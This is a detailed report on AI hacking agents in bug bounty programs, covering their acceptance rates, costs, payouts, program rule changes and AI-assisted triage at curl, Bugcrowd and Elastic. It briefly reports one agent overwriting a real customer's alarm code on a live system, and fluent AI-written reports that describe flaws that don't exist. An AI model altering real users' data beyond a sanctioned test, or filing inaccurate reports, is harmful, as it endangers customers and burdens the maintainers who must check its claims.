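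Google's researchers attribute this largely to research programs assigning agents to audit infrastructure and sensitive privilege boundaries, and don't take it as a sign that AI is naturally better at finding serious flaws. The catalog also omits most of what bounty hunters find on websites, such as IDORs in web shops, because companies often fix flaws in their own online services without requesting a catalog number.

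But these results suggest that flaws which are easy to confirm can still be serious, contrary to a common reading of the 2025 figures. The AI agent Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products that let anyone run commands on the server without logging in. A coded check can confirm such a flaw as easily as an XSS flaw, and attackers were exploiting this one within four days of the flaw's publication.

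### The hackbot of Thacker and JD

The best public evidence that the mix could change within bug bounties comes from a much smaller operation. Thacker and a partner known as JD, who works full-time as a cardiologist, built a hackbot that ran in the first half of 2026. Thacker reports 126 findings, which the pair sent to programs on HackerOne, to Google's own program and directly to companies. That total may include three findings by another company's agent, because Thacker's post lists those too.

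Of the 126, programs had accepted or were still reviewing 77, closed 35 as duplicates and closed 14 as informative or not applicable. Thacker describes 112 of them, or 89%, as "confirmed real". That is a ceiling, because a report in review isn't confirmed and the post doesn't say how many of the 77 were in that state. The fairest comparison is to treat the other operators' undecided reports the same way:

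| Share of all reports | XBOW, to June 2025 | FireCompass, second quarter of 2026 | Thacker and JD, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted or undecided | 57% | 25% | 61% |
| Duplicate | 20% | 39% | 28% |
| Accepted, undecided or duplicate | 77% | 63% | 89% |
| Informative or not applicable | 23% | 37% | 11% |

On this basis, the pair did a little better than XBOW at getting reports accepted and considerably better at avoiding rejections. The pair's acceptance rate for decided reports could be as high as 61%, compared with 49% for XBOW. If 30 of the 77 were still undecided, the pair's rate would also be 49%.

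Severity differs more. The pair list 126 findings: 49 critical, 39 high, 31 medium, 3 low and 4 unrated. In total, 88 (70%) are high or critical, compared with a third of XBOW's. But at least two findings listed as critical still had the status "new", so some of the ratings must be the pair's own.

### What changed once the agent could log in

The hackbot's early results resembled the 2025 pattern. It tested many sites without an account and mostly produced duplicates and informative reports. When the pair tried to give it accounts, websites' bot defenses kept shutting it out, and at one point login attempts used 80% of its computing budget. The pair solved this by giving a separate agent an ordinary desktop computer and browser. Its only job was to stay logged in and pass its sessions to the testing agents.

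JD says critical findings then "started pouring in", especially IDORs and other broken access control bugs, and that nothing else improved the quality of the findings as much. PentesterLab likewise concludes that most of the work was in logging in, persistence, target selection and validation, and less in the model.

Thacker's post describes 51 of the hackbot's findings individually. Twelve involve an IDOR and only three are XSS. By a rough count, about 30 of the 51, including the IDORs, result from a missing or faulty check on who may see or do what. The selection isn't random, but XSS makes up only about 6% of it, compared with 78% in HackerOne's figures. JD, who wrote some of the agent's instructions, specializes in flaws in the code that runs in visitors' browsers, where XSS occurs. The builders' expertise therefore doesn't easily explain the small number of XSS reports, although Thacker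 had also written instructions for finding IDORs.

The login explanation is incomplete, though. By the post's descriptions, at least 15 of the 51 flaws needed no login. In several cases, a company had left open an interface that let anyone read or even change private records. A hackbot without an account could have found these in 2025.

Two other things had changed. JD says that Claude 4.6, a generation of Anthropic's models, "changed everything", because agents that had only sped up the pair's work began to find bugs on their own. The pair also made the agent persist. Left alone, it would spend twenty minutes on a site, accept the first plausible explanation for what it saw and stop. They first ran it in an endless loop, which wasted money on sites with little to find, then added a supervising agent to decide when a site was worth more time. Nobody ran the older models with the new login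 system, or the newer ones without it, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

### What the two people did

JD and Thacker had written the agent's specialized instructions over the previous year, based on their experience of bug hunting. They gave the agent its list of targets and read live transcripts of its work to see where it went wrong.

People also took part in some of the findings. The most serious one began with a key from Thacker's collection. The pair had to register an expired internet domain that had belonged to a partner company, and create accounts in its name, before the agent discovered that one administrator could promote another to the highest role. Thacker credits the finding to the agent and both people.

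The pair probably improved accuracy most by filtering out false findings. About 60% of findings were still false after the second bot had tried to disprove them, yet programs rejected only 11% of what the pair submitted. If the 60% rate applied throughout and all 112 non-rejected reports were real, the pair received about 280 findings and discarded more than 150 false ones. By the earlier estimate, XBOW's staff discarded at most about 120 out of nearly 1,200, so people contributed much more to accuracy in the pair's case.

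This difference is to be expected given the types of flaw. XBOW could check XSS findings with a browser test, whereas the pair had to rely on the second bot's opinion, and then their own, to check access control findings.

### Three levels of verifiability

How hard a finding is to confirm depends on what the tester needs besides the target:

| Needed for confirmation | Typical flaws | What remains open |
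|---|---|---|
| A coded test | XSS, SQL injection, SSRF, path traversal, remote code execution | Whether the owner allows the behavior on purpose, which is rare |
| Two accounts | IDOR and much other broken access control | Whether one user is meant to see or change the other's data |
| Knowledge of what the owner intended | Abuse of refunds, vouchers and approvals | Whether anything is wrong at all |

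The flaws a coded test can confirm include, in practice, many open interfaces that return private records, because a request without a login either returns the records or doesn't. Someone still has to recognize the records as private, but customers' names and addresses leave little doubt. Thacker confirmed one such leak by looking up Thacker's own record, which avoided reading anyone else's.

**Flaws that need two accounts.** A planted string can show that one customer can read another's data, as with Mara's invoice flaw. Two accounts can also reveal whether one customer can change the other's data:

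1. The tester logs in as the second customer and notes the contents of a harmless field.
2. As the first customer, the tester asks the site to replace them with a random string.
3. Back in the second account, the tester looks for the string and restores the original contents.

Software can run all three steps. Getting the accounts is harder, since a bank or a supplier portal may require proof of identity or a business contract for each one. Skipping the second account is risky. Thacker's hackbot proved a flaw at a home-security company by overwriting and then restoring the code that identifies a customer who calls to cancel an alarm, and the post doesn't mention a test account. If the agent had failed to restore the code, a real customer could have been unable to cancel a false alarm.

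Some behavior is a flaw only if the company didn't intend to allow it. Suppose an online store gives 20% off any order of three items, and a customer orders three, returns two and keeps the discount on the third. This may be a loophole, or the store may have decided that reclaiming the discount would annoy customers. An agent can't determine which by testing the site, however many test accounts it has.

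Sometimes the application shows what its owner intended. In one of Thacker's cases, an app grayed out the field for a delegate's email address after the delegate accepted an invitation, but the server still accepted changes to it. In another, a mail service's connector for AI agents let a user without the necessary permission move messages to the trash, while the service's ordinary interface blocked the same request. A developer portal checked membership on every page about an organization except one. An agent can find such flaws by looking for inconsistencies, without knowing much about the business, but this doesn't work for the discount at Larkfield, where the agent has nothing to compare.

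A company can also make a flaw easier to verify by writing down in advance how its software should behave. Wei points out that an answer key makes a hard mathematics problem trivial to check. If Larkfield wrote down that customers who return part of an order lose the discount, an automated test could place an order, return two items and compare the refund with the rule. Companies that test their own software can give an agent such rules, but outsiders in a bug bounty program usually have to guess them.

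### What is left of the claims from 2025

In the survey for HackerOne's 2025 report, 58% of researchers named business logic flaws among those AI tools were weakest at finding, more than named any other type. HackerOne expected AI to eventually find IDORs and logic flaws at scale, but said that finding them still required human reasoning. Prins wrote around the same time that hackbots were getting better at low- and medium-severity issues.

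These statements fairly described the hackbot record on access control in mid-2025, but not a fixed limit. XBOW's agent had already found the authorization flaw in Redmine with hand-planted canaries, and the badges on XBOW's HackerOne profile included access control. By mid-2026, two people using a commercial model were finding dozens of IDORs, many of which they rated critical. The 2025 figures are now too old to show that agents can't find broken access control.

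The claim about logic flaws has held up better, in a narrower form. In November 2026, Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, gave Zorz three examples of flaws where AI is less reliable: a refund process that someone can abuse, an approval they can bypass, and several harmless-looking behaviors that together let them take over an account. Thacker's partner-company case is a counterexample to the last of these, although people carried out some of the steps. The post also describes an approval bypass in which the sender of an invitation could accept it on the recipient's behalf, but another finder had reported that flaw first. None of the 51 findings resembles the refund example.

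Sprague also cited a survey in which 72% of researchers called business logic their fastest-growing category. This is weak evidence of a human advantage because 85% of the same researchers said they were building their AI skills, so some of the growth may come from flaws they found with AI. Sprague declined to say how long the advantage would last.

It is unclear whether other hackbots have made the same shift. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports from July 2025 to June 2026, but its published summary doesn't count hackbot reports separately or break the total down by type of flaw. Thacker and JD's results come from one team and predate the models released since the summer.

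## What payouts measure, and when an agent earns more than it costs

In Thacker's post about the 2026 hackbot, JD writes that "the real money is post-auth", meaning in flaws that only a logged-in user can reach. HackerOne's figures support this. In 2025, an insecure direct object reference (IDOR) earned about twice as much on average as a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw. But an agent's earnings are only a loose guide to how hard its findings were, because the size of a bounty also depends on who pays it.

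### What a bounty pays for

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) says the price of a security finding depends on how useful it is to the buyer, how scarce it is, whether the buyer gets it exclusively, the legal risk, and whether the buyer has a cheaper alternative. The cost of finding the flaw limits supply but doesn't set the price. For example, in 2024 the broker Crowdfense, which buys working attacks that will stay secret, offered up to $3 million for one on Google's Chrome browser. Google, which buys attacks so it can fix the flaws, pays up to $250,000 for a complete Chrome attack.

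Bug bounty programs also differ in how much they pay. In HackerOne's 2025 report, the median payout for a critical flaw was $3,000 in telecommunications and $60,000 in cryptocurrency, where a single flaw can cost a company its customers' money. A hundred programs paid $51.4 million of the year's $81 million in bounties, and the other 1,850 or so paid an average of $16,000 each. An agent that does excellent work for small companies can't earn much from them.

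A finder can also earn nothing for good work. Mara would have received no money for her report of the invoice flaw if it had been a duplicate, or if Larkfield had run a VDP instead of a bounty program. Zendesk paid Daniel nothing for a flaw, although Zendesk's customers paid him more than $50,000 for it.

### Average rewards by type of flaw

HackerOne published the total rewards and the number of valid reports for each type of flaw in the year to June 2025. Dividing rewards by reports gives the averages below. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from HackerOne's year-on-year changes.

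| Type | Average reward per valid report | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | $1,851 | About 0% |
| Code injection | $1,645 | +11% |
| Improper authentication | $1,355 | −14% |
| IDOR | $1,265 | −5% |
| Business logic errors | $1,131 | −20% |
| SQL injection | $1,074 | −1% |
| Improper access control | $1,001 | +1% |
| XSS | $635 | +8% |
| Information disclosure | $584 | +2% |
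| Misconfiguration | $445 | −5% |

Payouts probably depend more on the damage a flaw can do than on how hard it is to check. SSRF and code injection, which ordinary code can confirm, pay the most, well above business logic errors, which are the hardest to check. Code injection can let an attacker run commands on the company's server, whereas XSS usually affects one visitor at a time and often requires that person to click a link.

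HackerOne describes XSS and SQL injection as approaching saturation, expects hackbots to speed this up, and advises programs to "avoid overpaying" for such flaws. Programs hadn't followed that advice by mid-2025. Total spending on XSS fell, but the number of reports fell faster, so the average reward rose. Hackbots had supplied only about 3% of the XSS reports, too few to affect the price much. The average reward for business logic errors fell, which HackerOne takes as a sign that programs don't consistently treat them as premium findings. The extra reports may also have been less serious.

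These averages are probably too low, because valid reports can include unpaid ones from vulnerability disclosure programs. Across all types, the average is $954 per valid report, while HackerOne reports an average bounty of $1,090. If the two figures cover the same payments, programs paid for about 88% of valid reports and left about 10,600 unpaid.

The low figure for XSS probably reflects lower bounties, not just unpaid reports. For the average XSS bounty to match the $1,131 for business logic, programs would have to have paid nothing for 44% of XSS reports, or about 5,800. XSS would then account for more than half of all unpaid reports on the platform, though it makes up only 16% of valid ones. That's possible, given how many XSS reports XBOW sent to VDPs, but XBOW's reports are a small part of the total.

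### The break-even condition

An operator who lives on bounties makes money if

p × B > C + R

where p is the share of submitted reports that programs pay for, B is the average bounty, C is the cost of computing per submitted report, and R is the cost of human review per submitted report.

C has to include the runs that found nothing. Pesoli and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software. The run that found a much-publicized bug in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50, but the thousand runs together cost almost $20,000. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Likewise, R has to include the time people spend on findings they throw away. If a reviewer takes an hour per finding and submits one finding in three, each submitted report takes three hours of review.

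The two examples below use HackerOne's average bounties. The $100 computing cost in the XSS column is FireCompass's actual figure, explained further down. The other numbers are assumptions.

| Per submitted report | XSS | SSRF |
|---|---|---|
| Share paid (p) | 25% | 40% |
| Average bounty (B) | $635 | $1,851 |
| Expected income (p × B) | $159 | $740 |
| Computing (C) | $100 | $400 |
| Human review (R) | $50 | $200 |
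| Expected profit | $9 | $140 |
| Share paid at which the operator breaks even | 24% | 32% |

For XSS, the assumption is that many agents are looking for the same flaws, so most reports are duplicates or go unpaid. A browser test has already confirmed each finding, so a reviewer earning $100 an hour needs only half an hour to review it. SSRF flaws are rarer, so the agent searches longer for each one, but it has fewer competitors. The evidence is also weaker without a canary on the target's network, so the reviewer spends an hour on each finding and discards half.

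Both profits could turn into losses. If competitors halve the share of reports that get paid, the XSS operator loses $71 per report and the SSRF operator loses $230. Both operators also lose money if reviewers cost $250 an hour, the top of the range that Pesoli and colleagues use for experts. The XSS operator would do even worse in a program with a small budget. Wordfence paid an average of $206 per validated report on WordPress software in April 2026, and at that average the operator would need to be paid for 73% of reports to break even.

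If computing were free, the SSRF operator would break even with only 11% of reports paid. But it would be free for everyone else too, and more agents looking for the same flaws would file more duplicate reports, which would offset some of the gain.

### What agents have cost and earned

No hackbot operator has published audited accounts, and none of the public ones gives both income and full costs. There are three partial accounts.

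As of 2025, XBOW's agent had earned less from bounties than it cost to run, according to its founder, who told CyberScoop it was "quite compute intensive and not cheap". *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* puts its bounty earnings over two years at under $40,000. Divided among the 433 reports that programs had accepted by June 2025, that is at most $92 each, about a seventh of the average for XSS. Most of the programs XBOW reported to paid nothing, so the low figure reflects its choice of programs more than the quality of its findings. By comparison, HackerOne's average researcher earned $39,500 in a year, and the top one earned $1.08 million.

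FireCompass comes closest to an itemized account. It spent about $5,000 a month on computing, or $15,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and submitted 150 reports. That is $100 per report, or $789 for each of the 19 that programs accepted. At HackerOne's average bounty of $1,090, those 19 reports would have earned about $5,700 more than the computing cost.

FireCompass puts the agent's computing cost at about $5,000 a month but doesn't give the cost of its one daily shift of human review. If that was one person working eight hours on weekdays at $100 an hour, review cost about $52,000 over the quarter, more than three times as much as the computing. To cover both, the 19 reports would have had to earn an average of about $3,500 each. Some may have earned that much, since 65 of the 101 reports with a severity rating were high or critical, but FireCompass doesn't say what it was paid. Its point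 that $5,000 a month is less than a junior tester's salary is misleading, because the agent also needed a tester to check its findings.

Thacker's account is the most optimistic. According to his July 2026 post, any skilled hacker can now run an agent, "spending hundreds in token cost to find thousands in bounties". (AI companies charge for their models by the token, a unit of text.) The pair's largest bounty was $15,000, and programs had yet to pay for a good number of their serious findings. The post gives no totals for spending or income, and the hundreds of dollars don't include the pair's own time. By the earlier estimate, their validation bot sent them about 280 findings. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, just reading them would have cost about $14,000, nearly as much as their largest bounty.

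All three accounts fit the break-even condition. XBOW's problem in 2025 was the cost of computing, but by 2026 people were probably the larger cost for both FireCompass and Thacker's team. Pesoli and colleagues want operators to publish the number of runs, the cost of failed runs, the hours spent on validation and the engineering work behind the agent. Those figures would settle the question.

A company can also lose money on every report and still consider the campaign a success. XBOW and FireCompass both sell security testing, and a high ranking is good advertising. So continued submissions don't show that bounties cover an operator's costs. They would be better evidence if the operator were a freelancer with nothing else to sell.

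### How programs changed their prices in 2026

Several large programs changed what they pay in 2026, and most gave AI as at least part of the reason.

Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) came first, in March. Mozilla now requires anyone claiming a bounty for a Firefox flaw to supply a simple test case that reproduces it. It also gives its own automated tools seven days to find a new flaw before an outsider can claim it, because finders had been racing to report flaws before those tools found them. The top reward now goes only to attacks that take over Firefox's main, unprotected process. An agent that runs the same public tools as Mozilla will therefore earn less than before, even if it finds as many flaws.

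Google cut some bug bounties and raised others. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, the base reward for a memory error in Chrome is now $500, with more for flaws that an attacker could reach and exploit. Researchers pointed out that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous level. Google explained that AI had made long write-ups effortless and that its own tools could now explain bugs, so it would "prioritize concrete proof that a bug exists". It raised the top reward for an attack on its Pixel phones from $1 million to $1.5 million, and began to favor types of flaw that AI tools find harder in its Android program. Google still expected to pay out more in total than the record $17.1 million of 2025. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how Google's open-source program temporarily stopped taking reports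 of flaws in its products in October.

In May the Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne program that pays for flaws in open-source software, cut its rewards by more than three quarters. A medium-severity flaw now earns $297 instead of $1,843, according to Lyons (2026), *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*. An extract from the article on nostr.ae also gives the rewards for high-severity and critical flaws.

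GitHub followed in July, setting fixed payouts for the public and much higher ones for invited researchers. GitHub (2026) said it faced a growing queue of reports and wanted to reduce "noise". The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) says the public rates are at most half the old ones at every severity level.

| Severity | Internet Bug Bounty, before | Internet Bug Bounty, after | GitHub, public | GitHub, invited researchers |
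|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $9,250 | $2,257 | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |
| High | $4,429 | $1,009 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | $1,843 | $297 | $2,000 | $7,500 |

An operator also has to consider when a new price takes effect. GitHub honors the old prices for reports submitted before July 27, but the Internet Bug Bounty paid at least one researcher the new rate for a flaw reported months earlier. An operator who had paid for computing in the expectation of earning $1,843 would have received 16% of that amount.

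Microsoft instead widened what it pays for. In December 2025, it announced that all its online services would be in scope by default, including new ones as soon as they come out (Microsoft, 2025). According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, this brought in more than 300 additional reports, for which Microsoft paid over $800,000.

Microsoft's average payment still fell. In the year to mid-2025, it paid $17 million for 1,469 reports, or about $11,600 each (Particle News, 2025). The following year, it paid over $20 million for 2,531 reports, or about $7,900 each, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The newly eligible reports explain only about a fifth of the drop, since the average without them is about $8,600. AI may explain part of the rest, because it increased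 the number of reports in the second half of the year. If the additional reports were mostly about less serious flaws, they would have lowered the average without any change in Microsoft's price list.

The average payout across HackerOne had barely changed by mid-2026. HackerOne says its programs paid $89.1 million for 92,194 valid reports between July 2025 and June 2026. That is $966 per report, about 1% more than the year before. Most of the cuts described here came too late to affect that average much, or happened on other platforms.

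### What happens to reports when bounties fall

HackerOne's 2025 report looks at 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a program cut its bounties by at least 20%. Valid reports fell by an average of 22% from the 12 weeks before the cut to the 12 weeks after, and reports of critical flaws fell by half.

HackerOne concludes that researchers leave when payouts fall. That is plausible, but the published summary mentions no comparison with similar programs that kept their payouts steady. Some of the 22% decline might have happened anyway, because valid reports often decrease as a program ages and researchers run out of easy flaws to find. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) notes this trend at many organizations. HackerOne also has a commercial interest in high bounties.

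The larger drop in critical reports is more convincing because Google saw the reverse when it raised its rewards. Wang and colleagues studied a July 2024 increase that roughly tripled rewards for the most serious flaws. Google then received about 37% more bugs a month. The researchers couldn't show conclusively that the higher rewards caused this overall rise, but they found a strong response among high-value bugs. Experienced finders turned to more valuable targets, and a few highly productive newcomers joined. In both studies, reports of serious flaws were the most sensitive to rewards.

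Both studies mainly describe people, and the operator of an agent may respond differently to a bounty cut. An expert who can earn more elsewhere may leave after a small cut, but an operator who has already built an agent will keep running it as long as the payout for each report covers its computing and review costs. In the example, a 6% cut would wipe out the XSS operator's profit, while the SSRF operator could absorb a 19% cut. A company that runs its agent for publicity might not respond to cuts at all. A program that cuts its bounties to reduce AI reports could therefore lose its best human finders first, which may be why GitHub and Google kept or raised their highest rewards.

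### Whether earnings still measure skill

Microsoft (2026) decided in February to rank researchers by the bounties they earn, starting with its July 2026 leaderboard. It called this a more consistent signal of severity and real security outcomes. Earnings are a reasonable way to compare finders who work on the same products in the same year, and they are harder to inflate than a count of reports. They are less suitable for comparisons across years or programs.

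Suppose an agent reports 100 XSS flaws in one year and programs pay $635 for each, so it earns $63,500. The next year, with a better model, it finds 150. But competitors with similar agents report 90 of those first, and programs have cut the payout to $300 per flaw. The agent earns $18,000 for the remaining 60. Its income has fallen by 72% even though it found 50% more flaws.

Earnings can also rise without a gain in skill. In 2026, a finder could be paid for reporting a flaw in a newly eligible Microsoft service, though the same work would have earned nothing a year earlier. At GitHub, a critical flaw earns $10,000 for a member of the public and at least $30,000 for an invited researcher. A finder qualifies for an invitation with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low, so an established account will earn more than a new one for identical work.

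Economists handle a similar problem by valuing each year's output at the same prices. An operator could likewise publish the number of real findings of each type and severity, including duplicates, and value them all on one fixed price list. At $635 per flaw, the value of the findings in the example rises from $63,500 to $95,250, which matches the agent's improvement.

The cuts in payouts are also a poor measure of what agents can do. Google's preference for flaws that are harder for AI to find is some evidence that agents are good at finding the rest. But Google also pays less for Chrome reports because its own tools now do part of the finder's work, and GitHub cut its payouts because of its growing queue of reports, which would grow just as fast if most of the new reports were wrong.

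## How AI-written reports have changed the programs and the measure

A queue like GitHub's can grow because it receives more reports of real flaws, more worthless reports, or both. The open-source project curl has had floods of both kinds within two years, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures throughout. curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers.

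### curl with and without a bounty

curl opened its bounty program on HackerOne in April 2019, with money from the Internet Bug Bounty. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards over the life of the program. In most of those years, the team confirmed a little over 15% of submissions as vulnerabilities. Such a rate was nothing unusual. Sophos, a security company, has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions it has received since 2017, or 19%.

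In 2025 the number of reports to curl more than doubled and the confirmation rate fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed "AI slop" (fluent reports of flaws that don't exist), people whom AI had misled, and finders who argued at length for a "critical" rating but wouldn't help with a fix. In January 2026, according to ITPro (2026), seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, bringing the year's total to 20. None of the 20 described a vulnerability. The bounty ended on January 31.

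The team also moved its reporting channel to GitHub and received fewer reports. But it couldn't publish or label invalid reports there, so on March 1 curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were coming in at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all of them were written with AI, and the team was confirming 15–16% of them.

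| Period | Reward | Channel | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double earlier years | Under 5% |
| Early January 2026 | Yes | HackerOne | 20 | None |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Far fewer | Unknown |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
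| First week of August 2026 | No | HackerOne | 7 | 1 |

The August figure follows a month in which curl accepted no vulnerability reports, because its maintainers were exhausted. They expected a backlog of saved-up reports when they reopened, but Stenberg wrote that week that it hadn't come. The lull was short. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one rated high severity, a rare rating for curl. By November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

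Many of these flaws are old. In June, Stenberg put the median age of curl's published vulnerabilities at over six years, and one in that month's batch dated from 2001. He expects the flood to be near its end when newly reported flaws start to get much younger, because finders will then have run out of old ones to report.

The most recent count comes from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. In November the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five (11%), classed 36 as real bugs but not vulnerabilities, and found that three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Among ordinary reports earlier in the year, about 43% were "just a bug".

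That 11% isn't quite comparable with the 15–16% from the spring, because curl has raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Since October 26, it has also directed reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to its public issue tracker. If someone sends one to HackerOne, the team asks them to resubmit it and closes the original as informative. Over 90% of recent submissions rated below high severity. An agent that found the same real but minor flaw in September and in November could therefore have a "resolved" report from September and an "informative" one from November.

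### Money or better models?

Ending curl's bounty may have helped its confirmation rate recover by removing the financial incentive to submit low-quality reports. But the models also improved over the same months, and the reporting channel changed twice. With one project and no comparison group, we can't tell from the confirmation rate how much each change contributed.

Some evidence suggests that ending its rewards helped curl reduce poor AI reports. Reports fell in February, directly after the rewards stopped. In March and April, when curl said its slop problem was over, the platform Bugcrowd and the software maker Nextcloud still offered rewards and were complaining of large numbers of poor AI reports. If better models alone had solved the problem, they should have solved it there too.

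The evidence for crediting the models starts in December 2025, when curl was still paying bounties. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities that Stenberg was preparing to publish. In April he asked other open-source maintainers on social media whether they saw the same rise in good AI-assisted reports, and people from 27 projects said they did. One was Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, still pays bounties. The poll was informal, and maintainers who had seen no rise had little reason to answer.

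Bounty money doesn't fully explain curl's bad year either. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programs that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg says the reason is a subject for further research.

Ending rewards probably drove away some careless reporters, and better models probably improved the work of those who stayed, but this reading rests on only a few cases.

 

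Curl's report volume doubled while it offered no reward, so a program can't count on ending payments to keep its queue short. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare similar projects on one platform, some that dropped their rewards on a given date and others that kept them. HackerOne probably has the data.

### A steady rate on a growing volume

About 25% of submissions to HackerOne programs in March 2026 were valid and exploitable, roughly the same share as before, according to Rice (2026) in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*. Programs received a record 46,947 submissions that month, 76% more than a year earlier. The share of validated findings rated high or critical rose to 32%, from the usual 26–28%, while companies fixed only 19% more flaws. By June, submissions were up 92% from a year earlier, according to HackerOne's *H1 Platform Delivers Continuous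 Threat Exposure Management at AI Scale*.

Rice, HackerOne's co-founder and technology chief, takes the steady 25% as proof that "the signal is real", but it is equally a sign that the noise has grown. The table applies HackerOne's percentages to Larkfield, assuming it received 100 reports a month, fixed every real flaw, and spent 45 minutes reviewing each report.

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
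| Reports | 100 | 176 |
| Valid reports (25%) | 25 | 44 |
| High or critical (27%, then 32%) | 7 | 14 |
| Reports that aren't valid | 75 | 132 |
| Hours spent on those | 56 | 99 |
| Flaws fixed | 25 | 30 |
| Flaws added to the backlog | 0 | 14 |

Larkfield learns of 19 more real flaws a month, and the number of serious ones doubles. It also spends 43 more hours on reports that reveal no new flaw, and after a year it has about 170 known, unfixed flaws. If it can't hire more reviewers, it will review only 100 of the 176 reports, and about 19 of the 76 unread ones will describe real flaws.

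Wasted work can increase even when the confirmation rate improves, if the number of reports also grows. For every 100 reports in 2025, curl confirmed at most five and rejected at least 95. With twice as many reports and a confirmation rate of 15.5%, it would confirm 31 and reject 169, though many of the 169 would point to an ordinary bug.

Real backlogs have grown much as Larkfield's does. HackerOne says the number of open valid reports rose 131% from 2024 to 2026, even though the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62. Both can happen because the average includes only flaws that companies have fixed. A company that quickly fixes new, easy flaws and ignores the hard ones will improve its average while its backlog grows.

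But the monthly figures are hard to reconcile with HackerOne's annual total. A quarter of March's 46,947 reports is about 11,700 valid ones. If April, May and June were similar, those four months produced about 47,000 of the 92,194 valid reports in the year to June 2026. That leaves about 5,700 a month for the other eight, well below the previous year's average of 7,100. Perhaps programs hadn't yet judged many of the spring reports when HackerOne made its annual count, or "confirmed exploitable" and "valid" mean different things. The number of reports clearly grew, but the 25% figure is less certain.

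The 25% has also become less useful as a baseline for judging a hackbot. It once described mostly human work, but an agent that beats the platform average in 2026 is largely beating other people's AI tools. In Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports whose finders said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by April 2026.

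### Restrictions on who can report

Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, followed curl in April 2026. Its HackerOne policy now rules out payment for any report (Nextcloud, 2026). Techzine's *Nextcloud ends bug bounty program due to too many low-quality reports* says this includes reports of critical flaws, and that the company blamed a growing number of generic AI-generated reports. People can still report flaws through HackerOne, so the program has become a VDP.

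Bugcrowd kept its bounties and put restrictions on reporters instead. Its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, which Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* dates to March. Bugcrowd used the word "sloptimism" for reports that finders send in hopefully, without checking them, and announced penalties:

- a permanent ban for accounts that farm submissions, with an appeal only after an identity check
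- a review after ten invalid reports in a row, and possibly a 30-day suspension if the cause was unchecked AI output
- an identity check after ten invalid reports in total
- action against automated tools that claim common types of flaw when a program launches, before showing any impact

Bugcrowd has since gone further. Its *Verifying Your Identity* requires a live selfie and a government ID from everyone who wants to report to the bounty programs the company manages, except short-term ones that customers order on demand.

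An ordinary finder could easily submit ten invalid reports in a row without abusing the program. If each report independently has a 25% chance of being valid, someone who submits 100 has about an 80% chance of at least one such run. For a finder with XBOW's 49% acceptance rate, the chance is about 5%. Much therefore depends on how Bugcrowd conducts the review.

Some programs now favor finders with a track record. Bugcrowd lets them skip the usual triage queue. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) says that since February 19, newcomers without a Signal score can't report through HackerOne and have to contact the project's security staff on Slack. These rules spare reviewers a lot of work, but a new agent can't easily build a record in programs that only admit finders who already have one. Like HackerOne's limits after 2015, the rules can also raise the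 acceptance rate even if no finder has improved.

Few of the people who handle the reports support banning AI altogether. Bugcrowd argues that nobody can reliably tell which reports involved AI. Stenberg objects that many AI-assisted reports are correct, and that ignoring a real flaw because of how someone found it doesn't make users any safer.

### Elastic's triage agent

Another response is to have AI read the reports. Elastic, a company that makes search and monitoring software, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 600 to 850 in a normal year. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical one. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) describes the system it built to do the first analysis with Anthropic's Claude:

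1. HackerOne's own AI screens the report. Elastic's agent sees it only if HackerOne's AI has sent it on for validation.
2. The agent works out what the finder is claiming, who could realistically carry out the attack, and whether that person already has the same access by legitimate means. It applies Elastic's own rules. For example, some Elastic features are supposed to send requests to other servers, so this is a flaw only if it gets around a security control.
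3. A separate review scores the severity before seeing the agent's score, and then looks for mistakes in the analysis.
4. If the report seems worth testing, a temporary, isolated machine runs the finder's steps against a copy of the product. About half of these attempts confirm the flaw.
5. A human engineer reads the results and decides.

The system processes a report for about $2. At $100 an hour, the engineer's time would cost $50 to $100, although Elastic still pays for the minutes the final decision takes. On 764 past reports, the system agreed with the human verdict 85% of the time.

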